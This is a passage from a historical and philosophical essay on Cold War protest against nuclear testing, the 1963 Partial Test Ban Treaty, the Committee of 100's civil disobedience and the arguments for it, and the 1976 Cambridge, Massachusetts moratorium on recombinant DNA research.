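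The survey measured exposure, not illness, and Rosenthal wrote that the biological effects of such levels were unknown. No one tracked the donors' health at the time, according to the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*. The researchers never used roughly 100,000 of the 320,000 or so teeth collected. The committee took no official position on testing, although many of its members opposed it. This probably made it easier for schools, dentists and a federal agency to help. It also let tens of thousands of families take part in a study of fallout without joining a protest.

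### How officials responded

The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, denied that the tests damaged health and attacked its critics. According to Burr and Montford, its internal studies raised questions about strontium-90 in food. Congress held public hearings on fallout in 1957 and 1959, where experts disagreed about whether there was a dose below which radiation did no harm.

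Much of the argument was about how to describe a small risk to a large number of people. The commission's defenders stressed how little radiation each person received, while critics such as Pauling multiplied the risk by the population. In 2001 a federal study tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. That is about one death for every 15,000 Americans alive in the mid-1950s. Both sides could have cited this estimate accurately, the commission to reassure individuals and Pauling to demand an end to the tests. Scientists still disagree about the effects of low doses.

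Congress also looked for communists in the movement. Shortly before SANE's rally in 1960, a Senate subcommittee led by Thomas Dodd questioned one of the organisers, Henry Abrams, who would not say whether he had been a communist. Cousins dismissed him and SANE barred communists from membership, losing some chapters and prominent supporters as a result. Dodd's subcommittee also demanded that Pauling name the people who had collected signatures for him, and he refused. When the House Committee on Un-American Activities summoned members of Women Strike for Peace in December 1962, the group declined to screen anyone. Its supporters packed the hearing room and applauded the witnesses, and newspapers ridiculed the committee. SANE's caution had not protected it from suspicion, although by 1962 such investigations also frightened people less.

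In private, officials took public opinion more seriously. In May 1954 President Eisenhower told his National Security Council that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and suggested that a halt in testing would put the Russians on the spot. His administration was divided, and nothing came of the idea for four years. Adlai Stevenson, his Democratic opponent, called for a test ban during the 1956 campaign. But protest and party politics do not explain all the early interest in a ban. The Arms Control Association's *The Test Ban and the 1956 Election* shows that the State Department proposed a moratorium in late August that year, before Stevenson's speech of 5 September and a Soviet letter on the subject.

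The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it was stopping its tests, just after finishing a long series. The next month, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked a meeting of advisers whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". Eisenhower's scientific advisers had also given him military reasons to stop. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe argued that the United States would be ahead in nearly every class of weapon by the end of the year, so a ban would preserve its lead. That summer, experts from East and West met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to 5 kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other nuclear powers did the same.

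The moratorium began that autumn and lasted nearly three years. By late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to continue it, according to Boyer. The moratorium ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during the crisis over Berlin. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric tests the next spring. In November 1961, the United Nations General Assembly voted 71 to 20 for an immediate end to tests, as the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Newsletter* (1961) reported. The United States, Britain and the Soviet bloc voted against. The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

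### Explaining the treaty

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, but allowed them underground. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives protest most of the credit, though there are at least three rival explanations. At a Wilson Center event, he argued that activism and public opinion had led directly to the 1958 moratorium and to Kennedy's signing of the treaty.

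One explanation for the 1963 test ban treaty is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened the American and Soviet governments and renewed public concern about nuclear war. The treaty followed within ten months. But the crisis can explain only the timing. The United States had already offered a ban on all except underground tests in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, kept rejecting a limited ban until the late spring of 1963.

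The treaty was partial because the two governments could not agree on how to verify a ban on underground tests. Each could detect tests in the open from outside the other country, but underground explosions looked much like earthquakes on the instruments of the time. American officials wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. They first asked for about 20 visits a year, and Kennedy was eventually willing to accept five or six. Khrushchev offered two or three. He thought the inspectors would be spies, and later wrote that they would have found out how weak the Soviet position was. An American error made the disagreement worse. After underground tests in 1958, an Air Force office overestimated how often small earthquakes happened in the Soviet Union, which made many more inspections seem necessary. The work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for years.

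The superpowers also had their own reasons to want a treaty. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he particularly wanted to stop or isolate China. Khrushchev worried about a West German bomb, and the American negotiator Averell Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty against the Chinese. Some of Kennedy's advisers doubted that a ban on atmospheric tests would stop other countries from getting the bomb, but thought it was worth trying.

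The terms of the treaty are weak evidence that protest influenced it. The treaty banned the tests that put strontium-90 into milk, but these were also the tests that were easy to detect from a distance, so its terms would probably have been much the same if verification had been the negotiators' only concern. It also left the weapons laboratories free to go on working.

In January 1959 John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged Dulles to propose a ban that left out underground tests. Dulles replied that this was politically impossible, because public relations required the United States to keep asking for a complete ban even if there was only one chance in a hundred that Moscow would accept it. The record of this meeting shows that Dulles adjusted the American position to public opinion, though he was thinking of opinion abroad at least as much as of SANE.

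The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, who protested against nuclear weapons as a student, reaches a conclusion that fits this record better than Wittner's. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018), he finds that American and foreign protest made Eisenhower's government give priority to a test ban, when the president would have preferred other proposals. Protesters had little influence over the details once serious negotiations began, but they could help again when the Senate had to approve the result. Knopf's statistical study, *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998), found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms control during the Cold War. It covers the willingness to enter talks but not their results.

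One campaigner, Cousins, did take part in the diplomacy. He met Khrushchev twice, in December 1962 and April 1963, and carried messages between Khrushchev and Kennedy. In June Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University, which Khrushchev called the best by any president since Roosevelt. In *The role of Norman Cousins and Track II diplomacy*, the historian Allen Pietrobon (2016) connects Cousins's work with the breakthrough that followed. Leading SANE had given Cousins a reason to go, but he was useful because both leaders trusted him, not because of pressure from a mass movement.

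The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September. Burr and Montford attribute the treaty's wide public support to years of campaigning by activists and to the White House's own efforts. Opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, would have doomed the treaty, but Kennedy had won them over by agreeing to their conditions on continued testing.

Protest therefore probably had its largest effect between 1954 and 1958, when it helped to make testing the main subject of arms control. Without the protests, the three governments might still have reached some agreement after the Cuban missile crisis, but that agreement would have been less likely to concern tests. There is much less reason to think that protesters changed the terms of the 1963 treaty, since most of them had wanted a complete ban and the treaty still allowed underground tests.

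### After the treaty

The treaty greatly benefited public health. Strontium-90 in St Louis milk averaged 20 picocuries per gram of calcium in the first half of 1964 and fell to about 9 by 1967. France and China never signed. France carried out 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific and China carried out 23 before stopping in 1980, far fewer than the superpowers had been conducting.

The 1963 treaty did much less to slow the arms race. Boyer writes that the United States conducted more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. The comparison is a little unfair, because the earlier period included most of the moratorium, but some of the later tests were fifty times the size of the Hiroshima explosion. The physicist Bernard Feld called the treaty an "ecological blessing" and "an arms-control disaster". Underground tests also sometimes leaked radioactive material into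 the air. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes the Baneberry test of December 1970, in which a device buried hundreds of feet down sent a cloud of radioactive dust 8,000 feet into the air. The two superpowers avoided publicly accusing each other over such leaks. Governments did not complete a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

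Few people protested against the underground tests. In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem; by 1965 the figure was 16%. The Student Peace Union's conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, but 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton blamed the decline in protest on "psychic numbing", a deadening of feeling in the face of possible annihilation. Boyer thought this could not be the whole explanation, because people had faced the same threat in 1960 and had marched. He gave more weight to what had changed since then. The treaty and the easing of tension after the Cuban missile crisis made war seem less likely, a view he considered partly rational. With the tests out of sight, the weapons also seemed less real. Nuclear power gave the atom a more cheerful image, and nuclear strategy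 became so technical that outsiders found it hard to follow.

The campaigners' focus on fallout had contributed to the problem. It had attracted people who would never have joined a campaign about deterrence, and the treaty removed these people's main reason for taking part. Campaigners who still wanted to march soon had the Vietnam War to protest against.

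## The Committee of 100 and the arguments for breaking the law, 1960–1964

While American campaigners were pressing for a test ban, the British movement split over whether to break the law. CND's chairman, Canon John Collins, opposed unlawful protest and hoped to change policy through Parliament and the Labour Party. A smaller group, the Direct Action Committee Against Nuclear War, had organised the first Aldermaston march and had since tried sit-downs and occupations. Bertrand Russell was CND's president, but he had supported the smaller group for years.

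In 1960 Ralph Schoenman, an American graduate student, suggested to Russell that they try the same methods with thousands of people. Russell hoped to launch the new body after the Labour conference that October had voted for unilateral nuclear disarmament. According to CND's history of the split, Collins heard of the plan from the publisher Victor Gollancz, whom the organisers had invited to join, and was reportedly very annoyed. Russell resigned as CND's president that month to lead the Committee of 100, named after its hundred signatories, who included the playwrights John Osborne, Arnold Wesker and Shelagh Delaney.

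The Committee would not hold a sit-down unless at least 2,000 people had pledged to take part. This rule made it easier to volunteer, since nobody risked being one of a dozen people sitting in the road, and the police would find it hard to jail thousands.

### From Whitehall to prison

On 18 February 1961, as American Polaris missiles were arriving in Britain, Russell taped a protest to the doors of the Ministry of Defence and sat down in the street. He was 88 and, according to McMaster University's *Fused, Fizzing, and Ready to Go Off*, stayed for nearly three hours. The Committee claimed that about 4,000 people sat with him, though other estimates range from 1,000 to 6,000. The police arrested nobody. According to CND, its conference the next month kept to legal methods but congratulated the Committee.

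About half as many people came to the next sit-down, on 29 April. Michael Randle, the Committee's secretary, thought it would have failed as publicity without the arrest of 800 people. According to *Thousands of arrests* (Randle, 2020), the authorities reacted much more forcefully that autumn. The Committee had asked to hold a meeting in Trafalgar Square on 17 September and was refused after some months. Russell warned in a letter to *The Times* that closing lawful outlets would drive hesitant people to civil disobedience. Magistrates then used a law of 1361 to demand that leading members promise to keep the peace. More than thirty refused and went to prison, including Russell and his wife Edith.

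In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell* (1969), Russell recalls that he and Edith told their barrister to make sure they were not let off, but to try to keep the sentence to a fortnight. He told the court, "If you condemn us you will be helping our cause." The court sentenced each of them to two months, then cut this to a week because of their doctors' statements.

On 17 September thousands defied a ban on the Trafalgar Square demonstration, and police arrested about 1,300 of them. Police arrested another 351 people at Holy Loch, the Polaris submarine base in Scotland. According to *Many Gaoled Or Fined For Anti-Bomb Protests* (The Press, 1961), Delaney and the actress Vanessa Redgrave paid fines of £2 plus costs, while a Scottish court sentenced the campaigner Pat Arrowsmith to three months in prison. A civil liberties council reported in *Public Order and the Police* that officers appeared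 at times to have overstepped their powers, and called the authorities' precautions "unnecessary and unwise".

### Wethersfield and the Official Secrets Act

The Committee now called for 50,000 people to demonstrate at seven places on 9 December. One was Wethersfield, an RAF station in Essex that the United States Air Force used. A few trained volunteers were to get onto the airfield and sit in front of the aircraft while everyone else blocked the entrances. The demonstrators at the Ministry of Defence had wanted attention, but the organisers of the Wethersfield protest also wanted to stop aircraft from taking off for about six hours.

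The day before, police arrested six members of the Committee's staff: Randle, Terry Chandler, Ian Dixon, Trevor Hatton, Pat Pottle and Helen Allegranza. The Attorney-General, Sir Reginald Manningham-Buller, warned that anyone who joined the Wethersfield protest could face charges under the Official Secrets Act. Only a few hundred people came to Wethersfield, and none got onto the base. About 4,000 took part across the country, and police arrested 800.

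The six stood trial in February 1962 for conspiring to enter the base, and to incite others to enter it, for a purpose "prejudicial to the safety or interests of the State". Russell gave evidence and insisted that he was equally responsible, but the authorities did not charge him. The jury convicted all six and recommended leniency. The five men received 18 months each, and Allegranza received 12.

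In Hansard's *Official Secrets Acts prosecutions* (1962), the MP Sydney Silverman asked why people who had actually gone to the base faced only highway charges, with a maximum fine of 40 shillings. When another member called the case political persecution, the Attorney-General replied that the defendants' actions were, and were meant to be, "akin to sabotage" (Hansard, 5 April).

### What the House of Lords decided

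At their trial, the six wanted to call experts on the effects of nuclear weapons, the risk of accidental explosions and the difficulty of telling missiles from harmless objects on radar. They argued that if Britain was safer without nuclear weapons, grounding nuclear-armed aircraft could not harm its interests. Mr Justice Havers excluded the expert evidence. In *Chandler v DPP* (1962), the House of Lords unanimously upheld the convictions, though its five judges did not all give the same reasons.

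The defendants said their real purpose was disarmament and the obstruction was incidental. Lord Reid answered that a person can do one thing for two purposes, and that the Act covered "any purpose" prejudicial to the State. Lord Radcliffe preferred to call disarmament their motive, which did not affect their guilt. Reid had pointed out during the hearing that otherwise a spy could be acquitted by showing that he only wanted money.

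That left the question of whether grounding the aircraft was prejudicial. Reid held that arming and placing the forces had for centuries been a matter for the Crown alone. People could campaign to change the policy, but they could not challenge it in court while it stood. He confined this to defence, and did not accept that ministers in general have the last word on the public interest. Radcliffe thought the question unsuited to any court. Even if a jury accepted every fact the defendants wanted to prove about nuclear war, he said, it would still have to weigh those facts against diplomatic, military and moral considerations, and people had always run great risks for things they prized.

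Lord Devlin reached the same result by different reasoning. He thought it was for the jury to decide whether a purpose was prejudicial, and that no judge could order a jury to convict. He also wanted the courts to watch for governments that exaggerated their interests to stop something they disliked. But he took "interests of the State" to mean its interests under its existing policy, not under a better one. A factory owner, for example, has an interest in keeping his factory open, even if an expert could show that he would be better off closing it. On this reading, evidence in favour of disarmament was irrelevant.

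The judges also discussed a man who runs onto an airfield because he knows someone has hidden a time bomb on an aircraft. Radcliffe thought him innocent, because he obstructs the aircraft only to prevent a disaster. Lord Hodson added that the man's belief would be relevant even if it was unfounded. The defendants could have said that this described them exactly. One difference is that stopping the aircraft saves the people on it, whereas grounding a squadron for six hours would not have prevented a nuclear war. The protest could have prevented one only by changing people's minds. Devlin was still unhappy with the distinction, because he thought it took the man's motive into account after the court had excluded the protesters' motives.

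*Chandler* depended on the wording of one Act and did not decide the scope of the necessity defence, which excuses an offence committed to prevent a greater and imminent harm. But it showed that a court could accept that defendants were sincere and still refuse to consider whether they were right, a difficulty that British climate protesters would meet again.

### Russell's argument

Russell made his case in several places. *Act or Perish*, the Committee's founding statement, which he wrote with the clergyman Michael Scott, is reprinted in his autobiography with a speech he gave in Birmingham in April 1961. He also wrote *Civil Disobedience*, an article in the *New Statesman* of 17 February 1961. Together they amount to this argument:

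1. Unless the great powers change their policies, a nuclear war is almost certain to come soon, and it will probably end the human race.
2. Most people do not know this, because governments, politicians and the press mislead them.
3. Lawful campaigning alone cannot inform enough people in time.
4. Newspapers report nonviolent lawbreaking, and then report the reasons for it.
5. Once enough people know the facts, they will make their governments change course.
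6. Preventing extinction matters more than obeying laws such as those against obstruction.

Therefore, people who understand the danger should break such laws, openly and without violence.

Russell based his view of the size of the risk partly on other people's forecasts. Oskar Morgenstern, an American defence expert, had written that thermonuclear war was more likely than not. The scientist and novelist C. P. Snow had said that some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years. Neither statement predicted extinction. Russell went further in Birmingham, where he told young campaigners that unless policies changed radically it was "in the highest degree improbable" that any of them would be alive ten years later.

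Governments kept their nuclear weapons and built more, and Russell's listeners survived. If his phrase meant a 5% chance of surviving ten years, he was assuming a risk of about 26% a year, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. Ten years without a nuclear war were about 18 times as likely at an annual risk of 1% as at 26%. But even 1% a year comes to nearly 10% over a decade, and the Cuban missile crisis came only 18 months after the speech. Russell was probably right that the danger was serious but wrong that nuclear war was nearly certain. The mistake matters because his case for urgency depended on that near-certainty.

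The argument also doesn't show that British disarmament would reduce the danger. The Committee's immediate aim was for Britain to give up nuclear weapons, but the United States and the Soviet Union could have fought the war Russell feared without any British bombs. Russell thought that American bases made Britain a target, and hoped that British disarmament would lead to wider change. Supporters of deterrence thought that the danger would increase if Britain disarmed alone, and someone could accept all six premises and still agree with them.

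Russell's complaint about the press was partly justified. The Prime Minister had said that the two governments would consult before anyone fired a Polaris missile, and the American government had denied it. A newspaper had refused to print Russell's reply to an article that called opposition to unilateral disarmament "the voice of sanity". But CND had received wide coverage, and many people had heard the case for disarmament and rejected it. The *New Statesman* gave Russell several columns although its editors disagreed with his assumptions and his tactics. He conceded that the press was "becoming used to" CND's activities, which is a complaint about lost novelty more than censorship.

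The movement also won support within the Labour Party, whose conference voted for unilateral disarmament in October 1960, the month the Committee began. Labour's leader, Hugh Gaitskell, refused to accept the vote, and the party reversed it a year later. Lawful campaigning had come closer to success than Russell acknowledged, though anyone who expected to be dead within ten years had reason to think it too slow.

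There is good evidence that lawbreaking attracted attention. After the February sit-down, newspapers in Britain and abroad asked Russell for statements that he thought they would previously have rejected. New Zealand's Christchurch *Press* covered the September arrests in *Mass Sit-Down in Trafalgar Square* (1961), and The Texas Observer (1961) printed Russell's message from prison. But sit-downs could lose their novelty, as marches had. The Committee gained little when police arrested 1,172 people in London in March 1962.

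There is much less evidence that attention changed minds. The political scientist William Snyder found that public support for unilateral disarmament fell during the Committee's most active period. This may have been a negative radical flank effect, in which the Committee's tactics put people off the cause it shared with CND. The fall may equally have been a reaction to the Berlin crisis and the Soviet Union's return to nuclear testing in the same months.

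Russell defended breaking the law by comparing the Committee with early Christians who refused to worship the emperor, and by pointing out that the Allies had punished Germans for obeying atrocious orders. But those Christians and Germans had been ordered to do wrong themselves, whereas nobody had to do anything wicked to obey the law against blocking Whitehall. Russell recognised the difference, and said that breaking the law as propaganda was hard to justify except in extreme cases. He justified it by its expected results. "With me it is purely a practical question," he said in a remark that CND quotes. If so, his argument depends on how accurately he estimated the danger and what the sit-downs would achieve.

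### Theories of civil disobedience

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady observes in a review of Kimberley Brownlee's *Conscience and Conviction* (2012) that philosophers with liberal democratic commitments tend to treat civil disobedience cautiously. They usually begin with a duty to obey the laws of a reasonably just society and ask what could override it. Most of them have had ordinary injustices in mind, so it is unclear how well their theories apply to a danger of extinction whose probability is disputed and whose victims would include people with no vote.

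The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Rawls's three conditions for justified civil disobedience. Protesters should oppose a serious and long-standing injustice by appealing to widely accepted principles. They should act only as a last resort, and they should coordinate with other aggrieved minorities so that their combined disobedience does not become destabilising. Rawls considered racial segregation a suitable target, but not economic inequality, because everyone could recognise that segregation was wrong.

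Russell's campaign fits these conditions badly. Nuclear weapons endangered the ministers who chose them as much as anyone else, so the policy did not look like a majority depriving a minority of its rights. It looks more like an injustice if future people are counted, because the living were taking a risk partly at the expense of those future people. But Rawls required a wrong that nearly everyone could see, and few people will see one while experts dispute how likely a disaster is. His rule that lawbreaking must be a last resort is more flexible, because protesters may give up on lawful means once the majority has proved immovable or apathetic. A short deadline leaves them less time to find out whether it is. But it would have been hard to call the majority immovable in the month of the Labour vote.

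Ronald Dworkin thought anti-nuclear disobedience unjustifiable to the extent that it depended on judgements of policy rather than fundamental principles. Robert Goodin replied that the line between justice and policy is flimsy and arbitrary. The risk of extinction supports Goodin's view, because an argument about whether a missile base makes war more likely is also an argument about whether one generation may gamble with the existence of every later one, which is surely a question of justice as well as policy.

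Peter Singer allows protesters more grounds for breaking the law. In *Democracy and Disobedience* (1973), he treats democratic decisions as a fair compromise between people who disagree, which gives the losers a special reason to obey. But he also describes civil disobedience as "a plea for reconsideration" and allows appeals to moral principles other than justice, such as those about the treatment of animals. Under this theory, Russell had to show that the danger deserved another look, which is easier when the probability is in dispute, but he did not have to prove his forecast.

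Extinction also weakens the argument from fair compromise. The losers of a vote can normally try again at the next election, but nobody can reverse extinction, and future people had no part in the compromise. Still, if the majority thinks again and still wants the bomb, it becomes harder to describe further sit-downs as a plea to reconsider.

Brownlee starts from conscience and defends a moral right to civil disobedience that covers sincere protesters whether or not their particular act is justified. She expects them to persuade rather than coerce. This right would protect a protester whose forecast turned out to be wrong, and Russell's willingness to go to prison was good evidence of his sincerity. The size of the danger adds little, because a sincere protester against a new road would have the same right. So the right doesn't show that Russell was correct to sit down, and his sincerity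 gave him no special authority to speak for future people. Her account fits the Whitehall sit-down better than the plan for Wethersfield, where the organisers wanted to stop aircraft as well as persuade the public.

Candice Delmas goes furthest, in *A Duty to Resist* (2018). Philosophers often base the duty to obey the law on justice, fairness, membership of a community or a Samaritan duty to help people in danger. Delmas argues that these same principles can require people to resist injustice, sometimes by covert or otherwise "uncivil" means. For example, a group from the Committee's circle calling itself Spies for Peace secretly raided a bunker at Warren Row, near Reading, and at Easter 1963 revealed government plans for ruling the country after a nuclear attack. Rawls would not count this as civil disobedience, because he requires civil disobedience to be open. Delmas's argument leaves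 open whether the raid was justified, and the secrecy of the plans is a point in its favour.

The duty to help people in danger comes closest to Russell's claim that resisting nuclear war was imperative, since no emergency could have more victims. But it is harder to show that people had a duty to resist than that they were permitted to. A citizen in 1961 who had studied the evidence and concluded that deterrence reduced the risk of war had not plainly failed in a duty, as someone who walks past a drowning child has. It is also unclear whether anyone can rescue future people in the ordinary sense, because without the rescue they would never exist.

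### Objections and replies

Any group that forecast a catastrophe could use Russell's argument to justify breaking the law, even if it thought the catastrophe very unlikely. About three billion people were alive in 1961, so a group that saw a one-in-a-million chance of extinction could say that removing the risk would save 3,000 lives on average, which is enough to excuse blocking a road. Devlin raised a legal version of this problem in *Chandler*. He said that if defendants could argue about the nation's true interests, high-minded spies could argue that the nation would be better off defeated.

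That arithmetic leaves out the chance that the protest will work. If a sit-down has one chance in a million of removing the danger, the expected number of lives saved falls from 3,000 to 0.003. With a 10% chance of extinction, the same sit-down would save 300 lives on average, so a credible forecast still makes a large difference. Someone must then decide which forecasts are credible. Willingness to go to prison is a poor test, because fanatics will go too. A better test is whether people outside the movement can check the evidence. Russell could point to flights of geese that had appeared to be Soviet missiles, and to experts who did not belong to CND. This test would exclude cranks but not honest mistakes, since some of those experts were wrong about the timing.

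Critics have also called civil disobedience arrogant, and a form of political "blackmail", because a minority that has lost a vote tries to get its way regardless. The Bishop of Willesden accused the Committee of this in *The Guardian* in March 1961. Russell replied that unarmed people could not impose their will on the state and could succeed "only by persuasion", and that if they ever became strong enough to bully anyone, they would no longer need such methods. This is a fair answer for a few thousand people sitting in Whitehall, but it would be less convincing for a movement of a million. Two months earlier, Russell himself had written in the *New Statesman* that mass disobedience could "compel the so-called statesmen" to give way.

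Protesters could also reply that a majority may accept a risk for itself but is not entitled to accept it for everyone who might come later. But supporters of deterrence said that they too were protecting future generations, from war or from Soviet rule. The interests of future people are a reason to take the danger seriously, but informed people could still reasonably disagree about which policy would reduce it.

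Violence is the hardest problem for Russell's argument. If saving humanity outweighs the law against obstruction, it might seem to outweigh the laws against sabotage or even murder. Russell and the Committee were firmly nonviolent, but his premises about the danger don't explain why. Rawls thought that violence obscures a protest's message. The political theorist Karuna Mantena reads Gandhi and Martin Luther King Jr. as rejecting violence largely because they thought it futile and likely to corrupt whatever came after. An attack on a nuclear base might also have started the war that the protesters feared.

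All of these replies depend on violence being ineffective, and the research that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites for nonviolence concerns campaigns against dictators and colonial powers. People who believe that killing the innocent is always wrong don't need this evidence. For everyone else, the better reason to reject violence is that forecasts of catastrophe are often mistaken. The protesters who sat down in Whitehall because they expected to be dead by 1971 gave up an afternoon and delayed some traffic, but killing someone for the same belief would have been irreversible.

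### Why the Committee faded

The Committee never again matched the numbers of September 1961. Some of its main organisers were now in prison, and its supporters knew that a sit-down at a base could lead to an Official Secrets charge instead of a £2 fine. The Committee had hoped to fill the jails until the government gave way, but the authorities imprisoned a few organisers and gave most others small penalties.

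Russell called for 7,000 people to sit down outside the Air Ministry on 9 September 1962, and the Committee cancelled the protest when far fewer pledged to come. The pledge rule had reassured people while the movement was growing, but now it made the Committee's weakness public. Russell resigned the following winter, and several other well-known members left.

Members had never agreed on how disobedience was supposed to work. Russell wanted publicity, while others, according to Randle, expected ever larger demonstrations to lead to a mass uprising and a kind of pacifist anarchism, though there was little sign of demand for this. For *'Fill the jails'*, Carroll (2011) interviewed 24 former members and found that many came from left-wing, progressive or anarchist backgrounds, and that arguments over the limits of nonviolence radicalised the group over time. Her interviews are better evidence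 about the people who joined than about those who stayed away, but a group with these politics was always likely to struggle to recruit the wider public.

The University of Bradford's *Archives of the Committee of 100 collected by Derry Hannam* describes how the Committee split into 13 regional committees in early 1962, with a national committee only to coordinate them. By 1963 the Committee was also campaigning against the Greek government. Tension eased after the Cuban missile crisis and the test ban treaty, which would probably have reduced its support whatever it did, since lawful groups shrank too. The Committee closed in the autumn of 1968 because its membership and funds had fallen. Splinter groups were pursuing different policies at the time, according to The Press (1968).

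The Committee did not change British nuclear policy. American submarines stayed at Holy Loch, and in December 1962 the government agreed to buy Polaris missiles for its own submarines. Randle thinks the Committee did change what people in Britain regarded as legitimate protest. He is not neutral, and the American civil rights movement was spreading the same methods at the time. But CND, whose leaders had opposed the Committee from the start, voted in 1981 to support "considered non-violent direct action" and to lead it if the occasion arose.

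## The dispute over gene-splicing research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1974–1977

The Committee of 100 began breaking the law because Russell thought lawful campaigning was too slow. Fifteen years later, the opponents of gene-splicing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, did not need to break the law because their city council had the power to stop the research. In the summer of 1976, the council halted the experiments that seemed most dangerous.

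Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They insert it into a host cell, usually a bacterium, which copies the DNA each time it divides.

The fears about gene-splicing began in 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in some animals, into the bacterium E. coli. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how she mentioned the plan on a summer course in New York and alarmed her teacher, Robert Pollack. E. coli lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that the altered bacteria would infect people and spread a cancer-causing gene. Such an epidemic would have been a catastrophe, though not an obvious threat to human survival. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he dropped the experiment a few months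 later.

### The scientists make their own rules

In 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with two collaborators to copy animal genes in bacteria, and more biologists began to worry. The next year Berg and other leading molecular biologists published a letter asking colleagues to put off the experiments they thought most hazardous. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American medical research, to draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting. Unlike the physicists who proposed a halt to bomb-making in 1946, the biologists did not need the government to agree, because they were doing the experiments themselves.

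The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. According to *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* (Leber, 2025), 155 people attended, most of them molecular biologists, along with 16 journalists, three lawyers and one medical ethicist. They agreed to end the moratorium and let the work resume under safety rules.

Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, points out that Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and could have explained that threat, was not at the Asilomar meeting. The Boston chapter of Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that had grown out of protests against the Vietnam War, was also absent. It sent an open letter saying that the public had to take part in such decisions. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, finds nothing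 in the subsequent rules to suggest that local communities would help oversee the work.

The NIH guidelines, issued on 23 June 1976, set four levels of physical containment, from P1, the least strict, to P4. A P3 laboratory had restricted entry and lower air pressure than the rooms around it, so that air flowed inward. P4 added airlocks, showers and treatment of waste. A second barrier, biological containment, meant using strains of bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

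The guidelines applied only to federally funded research. Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*, complained that most members of the committee that wrote them were already using the technique or planned to. Both writers belonged to Science for the People, but NIH did have a conflict of interest, because it funded the research it was regulating. Jonathan King, a biochemist in the same group, compared this to letting the tobacco industry write tobacco safety rules.

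### Harvard's laboratory and the mayor

Harvard wanted to use $500,000 from NIH to turn two rooms of its Biological Laboratories into a P3 facility. Mark Ptashne, a molecular biologist, proposed the idea. Local permit rules required a public meeting, which the university advertised in February 1976 in the classified notices of a Cambridge newspaper. The notice did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came.

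Scientists at Harvard were already disputing the plan. The biologist Ruth Hubbard and her husband, the Nobel laureate George Wald, opposed it, and their colleague Carroll Williams said he would move his office if Harvard built the laboratory. Hubbard argued that people who worked with E. coli would carry it home on their clothes and skin, whatever the air pressure in the laboratory. Science for the People's chapter at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed 150 technicians, students and others about matters such as safety training and clean places to eat. The group also warned that the new laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a daycare centre. These concerns made the research a question of public health in one crowded city, and Massachusetts law gave cities wide powers over public health.

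Worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to a Harvard committee meeting. On 8 June the weekly *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard", and a secretary pointed it out to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. Vellucci represented working-class East Cambridge and had feuded with Harvard for years, once proposing to pave over Harvard Yard for parking. He told reporters that a Frankenstein might crawl out of the laboratory. In an interview the next year, which Leber quotes, he admitted he had "played Frankenstein to the high heavens" because the press wanted it.

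Vellucci held the first hearing on the evening of 23 June, the day NIH published its guidelines. MIT's film of the event, *Hypothetical Risk*, shows him telling the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their technical terms. Ptashne said that the danger was purely hypothetical. David Clem, a councillor, saw a contradiction in Ptashne wanting to do the experiments because biologists knew so little about the genes of higher organisms, yet claiming to know enough to rule out an accident. Ptashne could have replied that a feeble bacterium will die outside the laboratory whatever genes it carries, but there was not yet much evidence for that.

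Vellucci proposed a two-year ban on all recombinant DNA work in the city. Berg and James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, wrote to the council in defence of the research. On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium. Scheffler describes it as covering all recombinant work, but Science for the People complained at the time, in *Current Opinion* (1976), that it covered only P3 and P4 experiments. The group thought the work still going on might be just as dangerous, since it had almost no physical barriers. It also objected that Harvard had chosen the speakers on both sides. The council later voted unanimously to extend the moratorium by another three months, as Strike reported in *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research*.

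The protesters were few and poorly organised. Science for the People had only loose ties to Hubbard and Wald, and other biologists who had doubts kept quiet for fear of looking like cranks. The protesters succeeded in July because the experts were publicly divided, the mayor was looking for a fight with Harvard, and five councillors were enough to stop the work. This is close to what Meyer's account of political opportunity would predict.

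### The citizens' board

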